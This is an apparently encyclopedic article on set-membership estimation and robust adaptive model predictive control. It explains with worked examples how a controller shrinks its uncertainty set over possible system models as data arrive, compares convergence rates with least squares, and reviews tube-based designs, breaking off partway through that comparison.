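# Shrinking uncertainty sets online as an agent gathers experience

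## Acting cautiously over a set of possible models

Robots, building controllers and learning programs often have to act before anyone knows exactly how their surroundings will respond. One approach, common to control theory and reinforcement learning (the study of agents that learn by trial and reward), is to keep a set of all the models of the environment that could still be correct, and to choose actions that give acceptable results even under the worst of them. Researchers call this collection of models the uncertainty set, or sometimes the ambiguity set. A set that is too large makes the controller overcautious and worsens its performance, while one that omits the true system can lead to unsafe behavior, as Li, Yu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Learning the Uncertainty Sets of Linear Control Systems via Set Membership*. Many schemes therefore start with a wide set and remove models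 as data arrive.

The idea combines two older traditions, robust control and adaptive control, which *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) describes side by side. Robust control looks for one fixed controller that works for all disturbances and unknown dynamics within a stated bound. Adaptive control keeps adjusting its parameters to the system, but it tends to overfit to the latest observations, and its parameters are not generally guaranteed to converge to the true ones. An agent with a shrinking uncertainty set keeps the worst-case guarantee of robust control and redesigns its controller whenever the set gets smaller.

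### A system with one unknown number

Most of the problem is already visible in a system with a single unknown:

x(t+1) = a x(t) + u(t) + w(t)

Here x(t) is the state at step t, such as how far a chemical reactor's temperature is from its target, and the agent wants to keep it near zero. The input u(t) is the agent's correction. The disturbance w(t) is the combined effect of all outside influences on the state, and the agent knows only that its size never exceeds 1. The coefficient a determines how a deviation carries over from one step to the next. By itself, a deviation halves at each step if a = 0.5 and doubles if a = 2. *Consistent Model Chasing Is Minimax Optimal* (Ho, 2026) analyzes exactly this system, starting from x(0) = 0, where the coefficient a is constant and the agent knows only that it lies between −Δ and Δ.

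A model, in general, is a rule that gives the next state from the current state, the input and the disturbance. In this system only a is missing from the rule, so each candidate value of a is a model, the interval of candidates is the uncertainty set, and the value that actually generates the data is the true model. A policy (control theorists also say controller) is a rule for choosing the next input from everything observed so far. The worst-case choice is the policy π that solves

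minimize over π the maximum, over a in the set and |w| ≤ 1, of J(π, a, w)

where J is whatever cost the agent cares about. Ho takes J to be the peak, the largest |x| the system ever reaches, because a safety limit is a limit on the peak: one bad step breaks it, however good the average.

The agent's uncertainty about a is epistemic, meaning that it comes from a lack of knowledge and that data can remove it. Uncertainty about the disturbance is different because the agent cannot determine future disturbances from past ones, whether one models them as random or, like Ho, only as bounded.

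### What one observation rules out

Suppose the agent observes x(t), applies u(t), and then observes x(t+1). A candidate value α survives only if some permitted disturbance could have produced that transition, which means

|x(t+1) − α x(t) − u(t)| ≤ 1.

Dividing by |x(t)| shows that the surviving values of α form a window of width 2/|x(t)|. The new uncertainty set is the intersection of the old set with this window. When x(t) = 0, the condition does not involve α, so the set stays the same. Keeping every parameter value that could have produced the data under a known bound on the disturbance is called set-membership estimation.

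Suppose Δ = 3 and the true value is a = 2. The first disturbance is 1, so x(1) = 1. Because x(0) was zero, this step gives no information about a, and the set is still [−3, 3]. The agent has no reason to favor a positive a over a negative one, so it applies no input. With a disturbance of 0.5, the next state is 2 + 0.5 = 2.5. The window is then every α within 1 of 2.5, or [1.5, 3.5], and its intersection with [−3, 3] is [1.5, 3], which rules out three quarters of the candidates.

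At x(2) = 2.5, the term a x could lie between 3.75 and 7.5. The agent cancels the midpoint of that range with u = −5.625. A disturbance of −0.5 then brings the state to −1.125. The new window is [1.4, 2.2], with width 2/2.5 = 0.8, so the set becomes [1.5, 2.2].

| Step | State | Uncertainty set | Input | Largest possible next state, in size | Share due to not knowing a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
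| 0 | 0 | [−3, 3] | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | [−3, 3] | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 2.5 | [1.5, 3] | −5.625 | 2.875 | 1.875 |
| 3 | −1.125 | [1.5, 2.2] | 2.081 | 1.394 | 0.394 |

The last column reflects conservatism, the performance an agent loses by guarding against models that are not true. At step 2, an agent that knew a = 2 would have applied −5 and could have guaranteed a next state of magnitude at most 1, while the cautious agent could guarantee only 2.875. In the actual run, the cautious agent's next state had magnitude 1.125, compared with 0.5 under full knowledge. By step 3, the gap between the two guarantees has fallen to about 0.4, roughly half because the set is narrower and half because the state is closer to zero.

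Each input in the table cancels the midpoint of the set. Acting as though a single best estimate were the true model is called certainty equivalence, and it is usually the opposite of caution because it ignores how wrong the estimate might be. In this system, using the midpoint is cautious because its largest possible error is smaller than any other estimate's. An agent using the ordinary least-squares estimate at step 2, a = 2.5, would do worse, applying −6.25 and risking a next state of 3.5.

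### The loop and the properties it relies on

In every scheme of this type, the agent repeatedly observes a transition, deletes the models inconsistent with it from the set, and re-plans against the worst model that remains. The planning method need not change as the set shrinks. The robust adaptive controllers that Li and colleagues describe use an ordinary robust planner, designed to satisfy its safety constraints for every model in a given set. The only novelty is that the planner receives the current set instead of the initial one.

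A plan that is safe for every model in the uncertainty set is guaranteed to be safe in reality only if the set contains the true model, a property called containment. In set-membership estimation, containment follows from the update rule. If the disturbance stays within its assumed bound, the true model satisfies every inequality, so no observation can remove it. Li and colleagues note that this holds without any assumption that the disturbance is random. A common alternative is the confidence set, which statisticians build from an estimate and its error, and which contains the true model only with a stated probability, such as 90 percent. The set-membership guarantee depends on the bound being correct. If the disturbance sometimes reaches 1.5 when the designer assumed a maximum of 1, the update can remove the true model, and later intersections cannot restore it.

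Uncertainty sets are nested when each new set lies inside the previous one. Updating by intersection guarantees this. With nested sets, a plan that is safe for every model in the old set is also safe for every model in the new one. Confidence sets are not nested by default, because a new estimate can shift the center and leave part of the new set outside the old one. The designer can prevent this by intersecting the two.

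Neither property makes the set shrink. For that the data have to be informative, and the standard condition is persistent excitation: the data must vary enough in every direction to reveal all the unknown parameters. Li and colleagues state it for systems with many states and inputs. Stack the state and the input into one vector z(t). There must be a number c > 0 and a length m such that, over any m consecutive steps,

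(1/m) Σ z(t) z(t)ᵀ ⪰ c² I.

This means that along every direction in the space of states and inputs, the data have an average squared size of at least c² over every stretch of m steps. When a is the only unknown, the condition reduces to x² averaging at least c². This conflicts with the agent's job of keeping x near zero, because the window of width 2/|x| is then too wide to exclude any values of a. Dual control is the study of how to balance gathering informative data against keeping x near zero.

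Excitation alone is also not enough to keep the set shrinking. Suppose |x| = 1 and w = 0 at every step. Each window then runs from a − 1 to a + 1, so further data never narrows the set beyond that. The disturbance must also come close to its bound occasionally, in both directions, and Li and colleagues assume this when they prove how fast the set shrinks.

### Ignorance that ends and variation that does not

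For the scalar system, Ho showed that the smallest peak any policy can guarantee is exactly 1 + Δ, and that the midpoint rule achieves it. The 1 comes from the disturbance and would remain even if the agent knew a perfectly, while the Δ comes from not knowing a.

Two steps are enough to show that no policy does better. First the disturbance pushes the state from 0 to 1 or −1, which reveals nothing about a. The agent then chooses an input. Whatever it chooses, either a = Δ or a = −Δ pushes the state in the same direction as that input (or outward, if the input is zero), and a further disturbance of 1 in that direction brings the state to at least 1 + Δ in magnitude. With Δ = 3 and the midpoint rule, this worst case is a jump from 1 to 4. That jump also reveals a exactly, because the window after it is [3, 5], which meets [−3, 3] only at 3. From then on, the agent can hold the state within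 1.

All of this depends on the coefficient a being constant. If a can take a new value between −3 and 3 at each step, past observations no longer restrict its next value. In the worst case, a aligns with the agent's input every time, and the state grows at least as fast as 1, 4, 13, 40. The peak is then unlimited, whereas it is 4 when a is constant over the same interval of possible values. Ho shows that with a changing coefficient, the guaranteed peak is finite only when Δ is below 1, and in that range the state stays bounded even if the agent applies no input.

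Real systems have both fixed unknowns and changing disturbances. Brunke and colleagues give the example of a robot whose payload has an unknown mass distribution, and Li and colleagues that of a drone in wind gusts of bounded strength. A drone carrying an unfamiliar parcel through gusts can learn the parcel's mass during the flight and stop guarding against other masses, but it needs the same margin for gusts throughout. Shrinking the uncertainty set reduces only the margin held for fixed unknowns. If a designer treats a fixed unknown as a disturbance, the controller keeps guarding against values that the data could have ruled out. Treating a changing quantity as fixed risks ruling out a value it will take later.

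### Keeping score over time

Regret is the usual measure of how much performance an agent loses while learning. It compares the agent with a benchmark, typically a controller that knows the true model. If c(t) is the agent's cost at step t and c*(t) is the benchmark's, regret after T steps is the sum of c(t) − c*(t) over those steps. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average loss per step goes to zero, so the agent's initial ignorance no longer affects its long-run average performance.

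A safe agent can have high regret, though, and low regret does not guarantee safety. Keep Δ = 3, let a = 1, and let a single disturbance of 0.25 move the state off zero, with no disturbance afterwards. The midpoint of [−3, 3] is 0, so the agent applies no input and the state stays at 0.25. The window is [−3, 5], which excludes nothing, so the same thing happens at every later step. An agent that knew a would have returned the state to zero at once, so with cost |x| the cautious agent's regret grows by 0.25 per step indefinitely, even though its guarantee on the peak is the best possible. Ho also constructs the reverse case, a policy that applies ever larger test inputs at ever longer intervals. If the score counts only the steps on which |x| exceeds a threshold slightly above 1, the policy's regret grows only logarithmically in T, but its peak is unbounded.

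### Origins

The set-based treatment of uncertainty took shape at MIT around 1971, when Dimitri Bertsekas wrote a doctoral thesis on feedback control of systems whose uncertain quantities have no probability distribution and are known only to belong to given sets. In *Papers, Reports, Slides, and Videolectures by Dimitri Bertsekas*, he describes converting the problem into a sequence of minimax choices and solving it by dynamic programming, working backward from the final step. Bertsekas and Rhodes (1971), in *On the Minimax Reachability of Target Sets and Target Tubes*, treated Nature as an adversary who picks each disturbance to defeat the controller, and asked when the controller can still keep the state inside a prescribed region at every step. They had in mind applications such as chemical processes and spacecraft re-entry, where engineers may know bounds but not probabilities, or must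 meet a tolerance with certainty. Their sets described disturbances, measurement errors and the starting state, but they assumed the dynamics were known.

Eli Fogel and Y. F. Huang applied the same reasoning to unknown parameters in 1982, in *On the Value of Information in System Identification*. Ho identifies the nested intersections of the scalar example as the structure that they and their successors studied. That literature treated identification separately from control. In some settings, it also had to weaken the guarantee that the set contains the true parameters. In *Set-Membership Identification of Systems with Parametric and Nonparametric Uncertainty* (1992), Kosut, Lau and Boyd guaranteed containment when there was no disturbance, but under random disturbances they could guarantee it only in the limit of infinite data. Robust adaptive control, meanwhile, pursued stability for systems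 with large unknowns, without certifying that its controllers were optimal in the worst case. Later researchers used set-membership estimates inside worst-case control loops. Ho names robust adaptive model predictive control, which re-optimizes a short plan against the current set at every step, as the most developed result.

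## How data rule models out, and how fast

When a single coefficient is unknown, each observation leaves a window of possible values on a line. With two or more unknowns, an observation restricts only a combination of them. Suppose the agent also does not know how strongly its input acts:

x(t+1) = a x(t) + b u(t) + w(t), with |w(t)| ≤ 1

The pairs (a, b) consistent with a transition satisfy |x(t+1) − a x(t) − b u(t)| ≤ 1 and form a strip in the (a, b) plane. Lu, Cannon and Koksal-Rivet (2020), in *Robust Adaptive Model Predictive Control*, call this strip the unfalsified set. In their general version, the system has many states and inputs, its matrices depend linearly on unknown parameters, and the disturbance lies in a known set with flat faces. Each transition then adds a fixed number of linear inequalities on the parameters.

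The exact set-membership update intersects the unfalsified set with the old uncertainty set. This keeps all the information from the observations, but Li and colleagues point out that the number of inequalities grows in proportion to the number of observations, and a planner that must account for every model in the set has to include all of these inequalities. Lu and colleagues therefore fix the directions of the set's faces in advance, so the update only moves the faces. The simplest choice of directions gives a box. A linear program sets the upper limit on the unknown a by finding the largest a compatible with the old box and the recent observations. Each side needs its own linear program, so a box for two unknowns needs four. In one of their simulations, the whole update took 2 percent of the computing time.

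The new box encloses the exact intersection, so it still contains the true model, and its sides never move outward, but the approximation loses some information. Suppose a and b each lie between 0 and 2, a square of area 4. Starting from x = 1, the agent applies u = 1 and the next state is again 1, so a + b is at most 2. That rules out half the square, but the remaining triangle still touches all four sides, so the smallest box around it is the original square. The agent then applies u = −1 and the state moves to −0.6, so a − b lies between −1.6 and 0.4. This transition alone moves no side either, but processing it together with the first limits a to at most 1.2 and b to at most 1.8, which gives a box of area 2.16. The exact set has area 1.32. Lu and colleagues process a sliding window of recent transitions jointly, which keeps some of the information that updating the box one transition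 at a time would lose.

### The least-squares alternative

A least-squares update starts from one estimate, the parameter vector θ̂ that minimizes the sum of squared prediction errors, and builds a confidence set around it. For a system with one state, the set is usually the ellipsoid

(θ − θ̂)ᵀ [Σ z(t) z(t)ᵀ] (θ − θ̂) ≤ c

where z(t) is again the stacked state and input, and c depends on the noise variance and on how often the designer accepts being wrong. The matrix in the middle grows with every observation. If the data keep exciting all directions, it grows in proportion to T, the number of observations, and the ellipsoid's width falls as 1/√T. The method needs no bound on the disturbance and works for Gaussian noise, which has none.

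Intersecting each ellipsoid with its predecessors to force nesting costs more than it seems to. A 95 percent region misses the true model 5 percent of the time, and the intersection misses it as soon as any one region does. If the agent goes on intersecting regions of the same confidence level forever, it will exclude the true model at some point with probability 1. (This follows from the law of the iterated logarithm, which describes how far running averages stray.)

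One remedy is to divide the failure probability across steps, for instance by allowing 0.05 × 6/(π²t²) at step t, which adds up to 0.05 over all time. This makes the region at every step wider, by a factor that grows very slowly with t.

### Measuring one constant

The difference in speed between the two rules is easiest to see when the regressor, the known quantity that multiplies the unknown θ, stays at 1. Each observation is then y(t) = θ + w(t). Let the noise w(t) be uniform on [−1, 1].

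Each observation implies that θ lies between y(t) − 1 and y(t) + 1. After T observations, the feasible interval runs from the largest y minus 1 to the smallest y plus 1. Its width is 2 minus the spread between the largest and smallest noise values, which equals the combined length of the gaps left at the two ends of [−1, 1]. T random noise values divide [−1, 1] into T + 1 gaps with an average length of 2/(T + 1), so the expected width of the feasible interval is 4/(T + 1), or 0.04 at T = 99.

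The least-squares estimate is the average of the observations. Uniform noise on [−1, 1] has a standard deviation of 0.577, so a 95 percent interval is about 2 × 1.96 × 0.577/√T wide, or 0.23 at T = 99. With the failure probability split across steps as above, the interval for that step would be about 0.54 wide before it is intersected with earlier ones.

Only two of the 99 observations determine the feasible interval. Since noise cannot exceed 1, θ must be at least y − 1. If the noise in one observation is 0.99, then y = θ + 0.99, and this lower limit is only 0.01 below the true θ. An observation with zero noise places θ only within 1 on either side of y. Least squares weights all 99 observations equally, and its error shrinks at the rate 1/√T as the noise averages out.

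Set membership's advantage over least squares depends on how often the noise comes near its limits. A uniform value lands within δ of the upper limit with probability δ/2, so the closest of T values is typically about 2/T away. If the density instead falls linearly to zero at both ends, the probability is δ²/2 and the closest value is about √(2/T) away, so set membership has the same rate as least squares. Gaussian noise truncated at three standard deviations has nearly 40 times less density at its limits than uniform noise over the same range, and the feasible interval becomes narrower than the least-squares one only after roughly 13,000 observations.

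How far the feasible interval can shrink also depends on whether the designer knows the noise limits exactly. If the noise never exceeds 1 but the designer assumes a limit of 1.1 to be safe, both ends of the interval move outward by 0.1, and more data cannot remove that extra width.

| Observations | Set membership, bound 1 | Set membership, bound 1.1 | Least squares, 95 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
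| 9 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| 99 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| 999 | 0.004 | 0.204 | 0.072 |
| 9,999 | 0.0004 | 0.2004 | 0.023 |

Overestimating the bound by 10 percent cancels the whole advantage by the 99th observation. The wider interval still always contains θ, but it stops improving. A bound that is too small is more dangerous because it can rule out the true model.

### When the set shrinks to a single point

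Lu and colleagues prove convergence for linear systems with constant unknown parameters and disturbances that are independent from one step to the next. They need two more assumptions. The disturbance bound must be tight: for every point on the boundary of the assumed disturbance set and every distance ε, the disturbance falls within ε of that point with some positive probability, at least p(ε). The data must also be persistently exciting. Let D(t) be the matrix that gives the response of the next state to each parameter. Its size must stay below some τ, and over any N consecutive steps

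Σ D(t)ᵀ D(t) ⪰ β I, with β > 0.

Under these assumptions, a parameter value at distance ε or more from the true one is still in the exact uncertainty set at time t with probability at most

[1 − p(ε√(β/N))]^⌊t/N⌋.

The exponent counts the complete windows of N steps. Excitation guarantees that the wrong value mispredicts the next state by ε√(β/N) or more at least once in every window. If the disturbance at that step is closer than this to the relevant part of the boundary, the wrong value is consistent with the observation only if the disturbance exceeded its bound, so the update deletes that value. Each window gives another chance to delete the wrong value, so its probability of surviving falls geometrically. The exact set therefore shrinks to the true parameters with probability 1.

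Bai, Cho and Tempo proved a result of this kind in 1998 for the exact set. Lu and colleagues showed that sets of fixed complexity also converge to the true parameters with probability 1, but their guarantee on speed is much weaker. Their argument pushes a face inward only when all N disturbances in a window are extreme, so the chance per window is p(εβ/(Nτ)) raised to the power N. For a scalar uniform disturbance and a window of two steps, that chance is proportional to ε², and the guaranteed rate is only about 1/√t.

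Their longest simulation had two states, three unknown parameters, a box-shaped set, uniform disturbances and a controller rewarded for exciting the system. The box shrank to 30 percent of its initial size after one step and to 14 percent after 50. It then nearly stalled, at 11 percent after 500 steps, before dropping to 1.5 percent at step 1,000 and 0.25 percent at step 5,000. Such long pauses would be expected if the box's faces move only after rare combinations of disturbances. A designer therefore cannot assume that a set has reached its limit because it has stopped shrinking.

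If the assumed disturbance set extends up to ρ beyond the real one, the exact set converges to a region within ρ√(N/β) of the true parameters. For the fixed-complexity set, each face can remain up to ρNτ/β away. Stronger excitation reduces both distances because it raises β, but collecting more data at the same excitation does not. With a constant regressor of 1, the first formula gives exactly the ±0.1 in the table.

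Lu and colleagues also consider sensors with bounded errors. The unfalsified set must then allow for every possible sensor error as well as every disturbance, so it is larger, but it still shrinks to the true parameters if both bounds are tight.

### From 1/√T to 1/T in a system with feedback

A designer who knows only that the set converges does not know how long that will take. The rate took only a short calculation in the constant-regressor example, but it is harder to derive for a real control system, where the regressor includes the state, which depends on all the earlier disturbances. Most earlier analyses of set membership assumed regressors fixed in advance. Li and colleagues were the first to prove a convergence rate for linear dynamical systems.

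The proof divides the data into blocks of m steps. With high probability, the data in every block excite all directions, so any wrong model has a large prediction error at one or more steps in each block. The model remains in the set after a block only if the disturbance at that step stays away from its limit. Suppose the chance that the disturbance lands within ε of each limit is proportional to ε. Then the probability that a model wrong by δ remains after all T/m blocks is roughly exp(−kδT/m) for some constant k, which becomes small once δ exceeds a multiple of m/T. Since m needs to grow only like the logarithm of T, the width of the set falls as 1/T up to logarithmic factors.

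Other researchers had shown that no method can estimate a linear system faster than 1/√T when the disturbances are Gaussian. The faster rate does not contradict this result, because it comes entirely from knowing a bound on the disturbances.

The new rate worsens more sharply as the system gets larger. With n states and k inputs, the guaranteed width is of order n^1.5 (n + k)²/T, compared with √(n + k)/√T for least squares. For four states and two inputs, ignoring constants, the set-membership expression becomes smaller only after about 14,000 observations. Li and colleagues suspect that this comes from their proof rather than the method. When they simulated systems of increasing dimension, the set-membership regions did not grow much faster than the least-squares ones.

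Li and colleagues' main simulation used a linearized model of a Boeing 747's longitudinal flight dynamics, with random inputs and either uniform or truncated Gaussian disturbances. With both types of disturbance, the set-membership region was smaller than the 90 percent least-squares region and shrank faster. They also ran the simulation with disturbance bounds 2, 3, 5 and 10 times too large. They prove that with an overestimated bound, the set converges to a neighborhood of the true model whose size is proportional to the overestimate, at the same speed as without the overestimate, and they report that the simulations agreed with the theory. They also propose a way to learn the bound from the data.

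In a separate tracking task, the same robust predictive controller used uncertainty sets from either set membership or least squares. With set membership, its performance soon matched that of a controller that knew the exact model, but this took longer with least squares.

These comparisons probably overstate the advantage of set membership somewhat. Li and colleagues computed the least-squares regions from general probability inequalities, which hold for a finite number of observations but, as they note, often have loose constants. The interval of width 0.23 in the example above is about as tight as a 95 percent least-squares interval gets, and general inequalities would have given a wider one. This looseness affects the size of the gap at any given number of observations, but not the difference in rate.

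Li and colleagues also assume that the disturbance set is a cube, meaning that every component of the disturbance has the same limit and comes close to it. Xu and Li (2024), in *Non-asymptotic Analysis of Set Membership Estimation for Linear Systems*, give the example of a power grid where renewable generation is the disturbance and some sites have much more capacity than others. A cube would overestimate the bound at the small sites and could leave some wrong models that the data never rule out. Xu and Li extend the analysis to any bounded convex set. For sets with flat faces, and uniform or truncated Gaussian disturbances, the rate is still 1/T.

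For disturbances distributed uniformly over a ball in n dimensions, the guarantee is only of order (1/T)^(2/(n+1)), which is 1/√T in three dimensions and T^(−1/5) in nine. A slice of thickness ε along a flat face has a volume proportional to ε, but a slice of the same thickness cut from the edge of the ball has a volume proportional to ε^((n+1)/2), so disturbances rarely land in it.

### Noise without a bound

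Work from 2026 relaxes the two main restrictions, bounded disturbances and linear dynamics, though at a price each time. Brändle, Chatzikiriakos and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Bounded Noise*, drop the bound. They assume that disturbances are independent with mean zero, that their tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's, and that the designer knows their covariance. No single observation can rule out a model in this setting, since any disturbance is possible, so they test the whole record at once. After the data are rescaled so that the covariance is the identity, a model stays in the set if its N prediction errors r(t) satisfy

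(1/N) Σ r(t) r(t)ᵀ ⪯ (1 + κ/√N)² I

where κ depends on the accepted failure probability. The true model passes this test with at least the stated probability.

The case of one state and one parameter shows why the method is slow. The average squared error of a model θ equals that of the least-squares estimate θ̂ plus (θ − θ̂)² times the average squared regressor. The test allows an excess of order 1/√N, so the distance from θ̂ is of order N^(−1/4). Making the set ten times narrower therefore takes 10,000 times as much data, compared with 100 times for an ordinary least-squares region and 10 times for set membership with a tight bound and uniform noise. Brändle and colleagues ran a nonlinear example with three unknown parameters. Between a thousand and ten million samples, the set's volume fell by a factor of about 1,000, as expected if its width in each dimension shrinks as N^(−1/4).

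Brändle and colleagues accept the slower rate for two reasons. First, their set applies to nonlinear systems whose unknown parameters enter linearly, while the sharper least-squares region in their comparison applies only to linear systems. Second, their set responds to a wrong covariance. If the assumed covariance is too large, the set may never shrink to a point, and if it is too small, the set eventually becomes empty. Each new set has its own center and its own chance of failure, so forcing the sets to nest requires dividing the allowed failure probability among them, as with least squares.

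### Beyond linear dynamics

In a bilinear system the input multiplies the state, so the same input has a larger effect when the state is large. Such models are common in energy systems. Yi, Lu and Yu (2026), in *Achieving Õ(1/ε) Sample Complexity for Bilinear Systems Identification under Bounded Noises*, show that set membership still reaches an error of ε with about 1/ε observations, up to logarithmic factors, compared with the usual 1/ε² for least squares. They assume independent random inputs and a disturbance whose possible values fill a known cube. The disturbance must have a symmetric, log-concave (and so single-peaked) density and come near each face of the cube often enough. The system may be only marginally stable, so the mean squared state can grow as a power of time. In their simulations the set-membership region was narrower than least-squares regions at the 90, 10 and even 1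 percent confidence levels.

*Finite Sample Identification of Analytic Nonlinear Systems* (Musavi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) covers a much larger class of systems, in which the next state is an unknown linear combination of known nonlinear functions of the state and input. Pendulums and drones with unknown masses fit this description. Under the paper's assumptions, the 1/T rate for set membership and the 1/√T rate for least squares still hold, and simulations of a pendulum and a 13-state drone agreed with this. The disturbances and the random part of the inputs must be bounded and must not be confined to isolated values. For the 1/T rate, the disturbance must also come close to its limits about as often as uniform noise does. The system must remain stable under these disturbances and inputs. The known functions must be real-analytic, meaning that a power series represents them near every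 point, as with polynomials, sines and exponentials.

This last condition looks technical, but it decides whether the set shrinks at all. A real-analytic function that is not zero everywhere cannot be zero throughout a whole region, so states that scatter over any region, however small, reveal something about its coefficient. Musavi and colleagues construct a smooth system that lacks this property:

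x(t+1) = a f(x(t) − 4) + b u(t) + w(t)

Here f(s) is exp(−1/s²) for positive s and zero otherwise, a and b both equal 1, the input is random between −2 and 2, and the disturbance is uniform on [−1, 1]. The state starts at 0. While the state is below 4, the first term is zero and the next state is at most 2 + 1 = 3, so the state never reaches the region where a has any effect. The agent learns b, but the uncertainty set keeps its full width in the direction of a, however long the system runs.

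## Predictive control that respects its limits while the set shrinks

To benefit from learning that a parameter lies in a narrower range, the controller has to act less cautiously, while still keeping the system within its limits as the range changes. Most schemes that guarantee both build on model predictive control. At each step, the controller uses a model to plan inputs over a fixed number of future steps, called the horizon. Among the input sequences that respect the limits on states and inputs, it picks the one with the lowest predicted cost. It applies only the first input, measures the new state and plans again.

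A plan based on a single model can break a limit if the model is slightly wrong. Robust predictive control therefore plans with a tube, a sequence of regions guaranteed to contain the future states under every model in the uncertainty set and every allowed disturbance. If the whole tube stays within the limits, the real system does too.

### How wide the tube has to be

The earlier scalar system x(t+1) = a x(t) + u(t) + w(t) now has a between 1.1 and 1.9 and disturbances of at most 0.05. The state must stay within ±3 and the input within ±1. The controller applies u = −x + v, where −x is fixed feedback on the actual state and the planner chooses v in advance. The feedback shrinks the gap between two possible futures by multiplying it by a − 1, which lies between 0.1 and 0.9, at each step. Without feedback, the gap could grow by a factor of 1.9 per step.

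Köhler, Andina and colleagues (2019), in *Linear robust adaptive model predictive control*, describe each region of the tube by a center z and a size s. They predict the center with the midpoint of the uncertainty set. Petrenz, Köhler and Borrelli (2025), in *Robust MPC for Uncertain Linear Systems*, restate the rule for the size as

s(k+1) = (ρ + ηL) s(k) + d + e(k)

Here ρ is the contraction, the factor by which the feedback shrinks deviations if the midpoint model is correct, and η is the half-width of the uncertainty set. The sensitivity L is how much a one-unit parameter error can worsen the contraction. The disturbance adds d at each step. The last term, e(k), is the error that a wrong parameter causes at the planned center, and it equals η|z| in the scalar example. In systems with many states, the region is a fixed polytope (a shape with flat faces) that the controller moves and scales,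 so the rule still tracks only one number per step.

In the example, the midpoint is a = 1.5, so ρ = 0.5, L = 1 and d = 0.05. Once the center reaches zero, e(k) is zero and the size settles at d/(1 − ρ − ηL).

| Half-width η | Worst factor per step, ρ + ηL | Steady tube size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.125 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The disturbance alone gives the tube a size of 0.1, even when a is known exactly. The other 0.4 in the first row comes from not knowing a, and narrowing the set by three quarters removes 94 percent of that 0.4. The first reductions shrink the tube the most because old deviations accumulate when the worst factor is close to 1. At η = 0.5 the factor would reach 1 and the tube would grow without limit, so Petrenz and colleagues require ρ + ηL to be below 1 for the initial set.

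The table assumes that the midpoint stays at 1.5. Suppose instead that the data place a between 1.7 and 1.9. The half-width is again 0.1, but the midpoint model now has a contraction factor of 0.8, the worst factor is still 0.9 and the steady tube size is still 0.5. The tube hasn't shrunk because its size depends on the worst model left in the set, and the data have ruled out only models that contract faster. Changing the feedback to −1.3x would shrink the tube to 0.125. With a fixed feedback, Köhler and colleagues can guarantee only that ρ + ηL never increases. This holds because the sets are nested, so the midpoint can move by no more than the half-width has fallen.

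### Tightened limits and a safe place to end

The planner checks only the center of the tube, against limits tightened by the tube's size. In the example, |z| + s must be at most 3. The feedback passes each deviation on to the input, so the size of the planned input plus s must also be at most 1. The controller has to reserve half of its input for corrections at the initial steady size of 0.5, but only an eighth after the set shrinks to η = 0.1 around the same midpoint.

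A plan covers only a finite number of steps, so a system can be within its limits at the end of the plan and still be unable to avoid violating them later. Suppose the planner looks one step ahead from x = 1.9. With u = −1, the next state is at most 1.9 × 1.9 − 1 + 0.05 = 2.66, so the planner accepts the plan. If a is 1.9, the state reaches about 2.61. Even the strongest available input then leads to a state of at least 3.9, so no plan can prevent the violation.

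The usual remedy is to require the tube to end in a terminal set, a region where a known backup controller can keep the system indefinitely without breaking a limit. In the example, the interval [−1, 1] works with the backup u = −x. The input never exceeds 1 in size, and for every a up to 1.9 the next state is at most 0.9 + 0.05 = 0.95 in size, so it stays in the interval. No plan starting from x = 1.9 is guaranteed to reach this interval, so the planner would have rejected any plan that might lead to x = 1.9.

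### Why yesterday's plan still works

Recursive feasibility is the guarantee that if the planning problem has a solution now, it has one at every later step. Without it, a controller could satisfy every limit now and later have no acceptable plan. The proof takes the plan from the previous step, removes the input already applied, appends one step of the backup controller, and shows that the result passes every check in the new problem. This requires no prediction of what the controller will learn.

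First, the new state lies in the first region of the old tube. That region covers every model in the old set and every allowed disturbance, so this step needs containment. Second, nesting ensures that the remaining inputs are safe for every model in the new set. Third, the old tube ended in the terminal set, from which the backup controller can supply the missing last step. This controller works for every model in the initial set, and therefore in any later set. The optimizer can use this plan if it doesn't find a better one.

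Suppose x = 0.5 and the planner chooses v = 0 throughout. The next three regions of the tube are [0, 0.5], [−0.25, 0.5] and [−0.375, 0.5]. If a is 1.3 and no disturbance occurs, the state moves to 0.15. That observation narrows the uncertainty set from [1.1, 1.9] to [1.2, 1.4]. With the same plan, the new tube starts at 0.15 and passes through [−0.02, 0.11] and then about [−0.07, 0.09]. These regions lie well inside the second and third regions of the old tube.

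The new midpoint model predicts a different center from the old one, so the new tube is shifted as well as thinner. Petrenz and colleagues use an auxiliary tube to bound the distance between the two predictions, and show that this distance plus the new tube's size never exceeds the old tube's size. The argument again requires the midpoint to move no further than the half-width falls. In the example, the midpoint moves by 0.2 and the half-width falls by 0.3.

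Each of the three conditions fails in a different way. Without containment, the real state can land outside the tube. If the controller used a range of 1.2 to 1.4 for a when the true value was 1.9, it would predict that a state of 0.5 would move to between 0.05 and 0.25, but without a disturbance the state would move to 0.45. The limits might still hold at that step, but the proof would no longer apply to the next one.

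Without nesting, the controller can be left with no feasible plan even though every set contains the true a. Suppose a = 1.35 and the set moves from [1.2, 1.4] to [1.3, 1.5]. At x = 2.2, an input of −1 moves the state toward zero for every a up to 1.4, but for a = 1.5 the state grows to 1.5 × 2.2 − 1 = 2.3. The state is therefore recoverable for every model in the first set but not for every model in the second. Without a terminal set, the old plan has no safe last step, and the system can end up like the one that started from x = 1.9.

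### Four designs and what they trade

In 2014, Tanaskovic and colleagues proposed the first of the schemes compared here. They described the system by its impulse response, which gives the output as a weighted sum of recent inputs, and used set membership to narrow the possible weights. Lu and colleagues note that the method enforces the limits for every model in the set, optimizes performance for one nominal model and is recursively feasible, but has no proof that the set converges to the true weights. It also applies only to stable systems, because the influence of old inputs must die out.

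Lorenzen, Cannon and Allgöwer removed this restriction in 2019 by working with states. Their planner chooses the center and scale of each region of the tube. In its basic form, their method also keeps the exact uncertainty set, whose list of inequalities keeps growing. According to Köhler and colleagues, the main drawback is that the planning problem has many more variables and constraints than an ordinary one.

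Their own design from the same year gives up some precision for speed. It covers the unknown parameters with a cube, which has the same width in every direction, and computes the tube's size with the recursion above. The smallest cube around a long, thin box can sit in many positions, some of which would stick out of the previous cube. The last step of the update therefore slides the new cube back inside the previous one, so the cubes stay nested. The planning problem is only moderately larger than one with no uncertainty.

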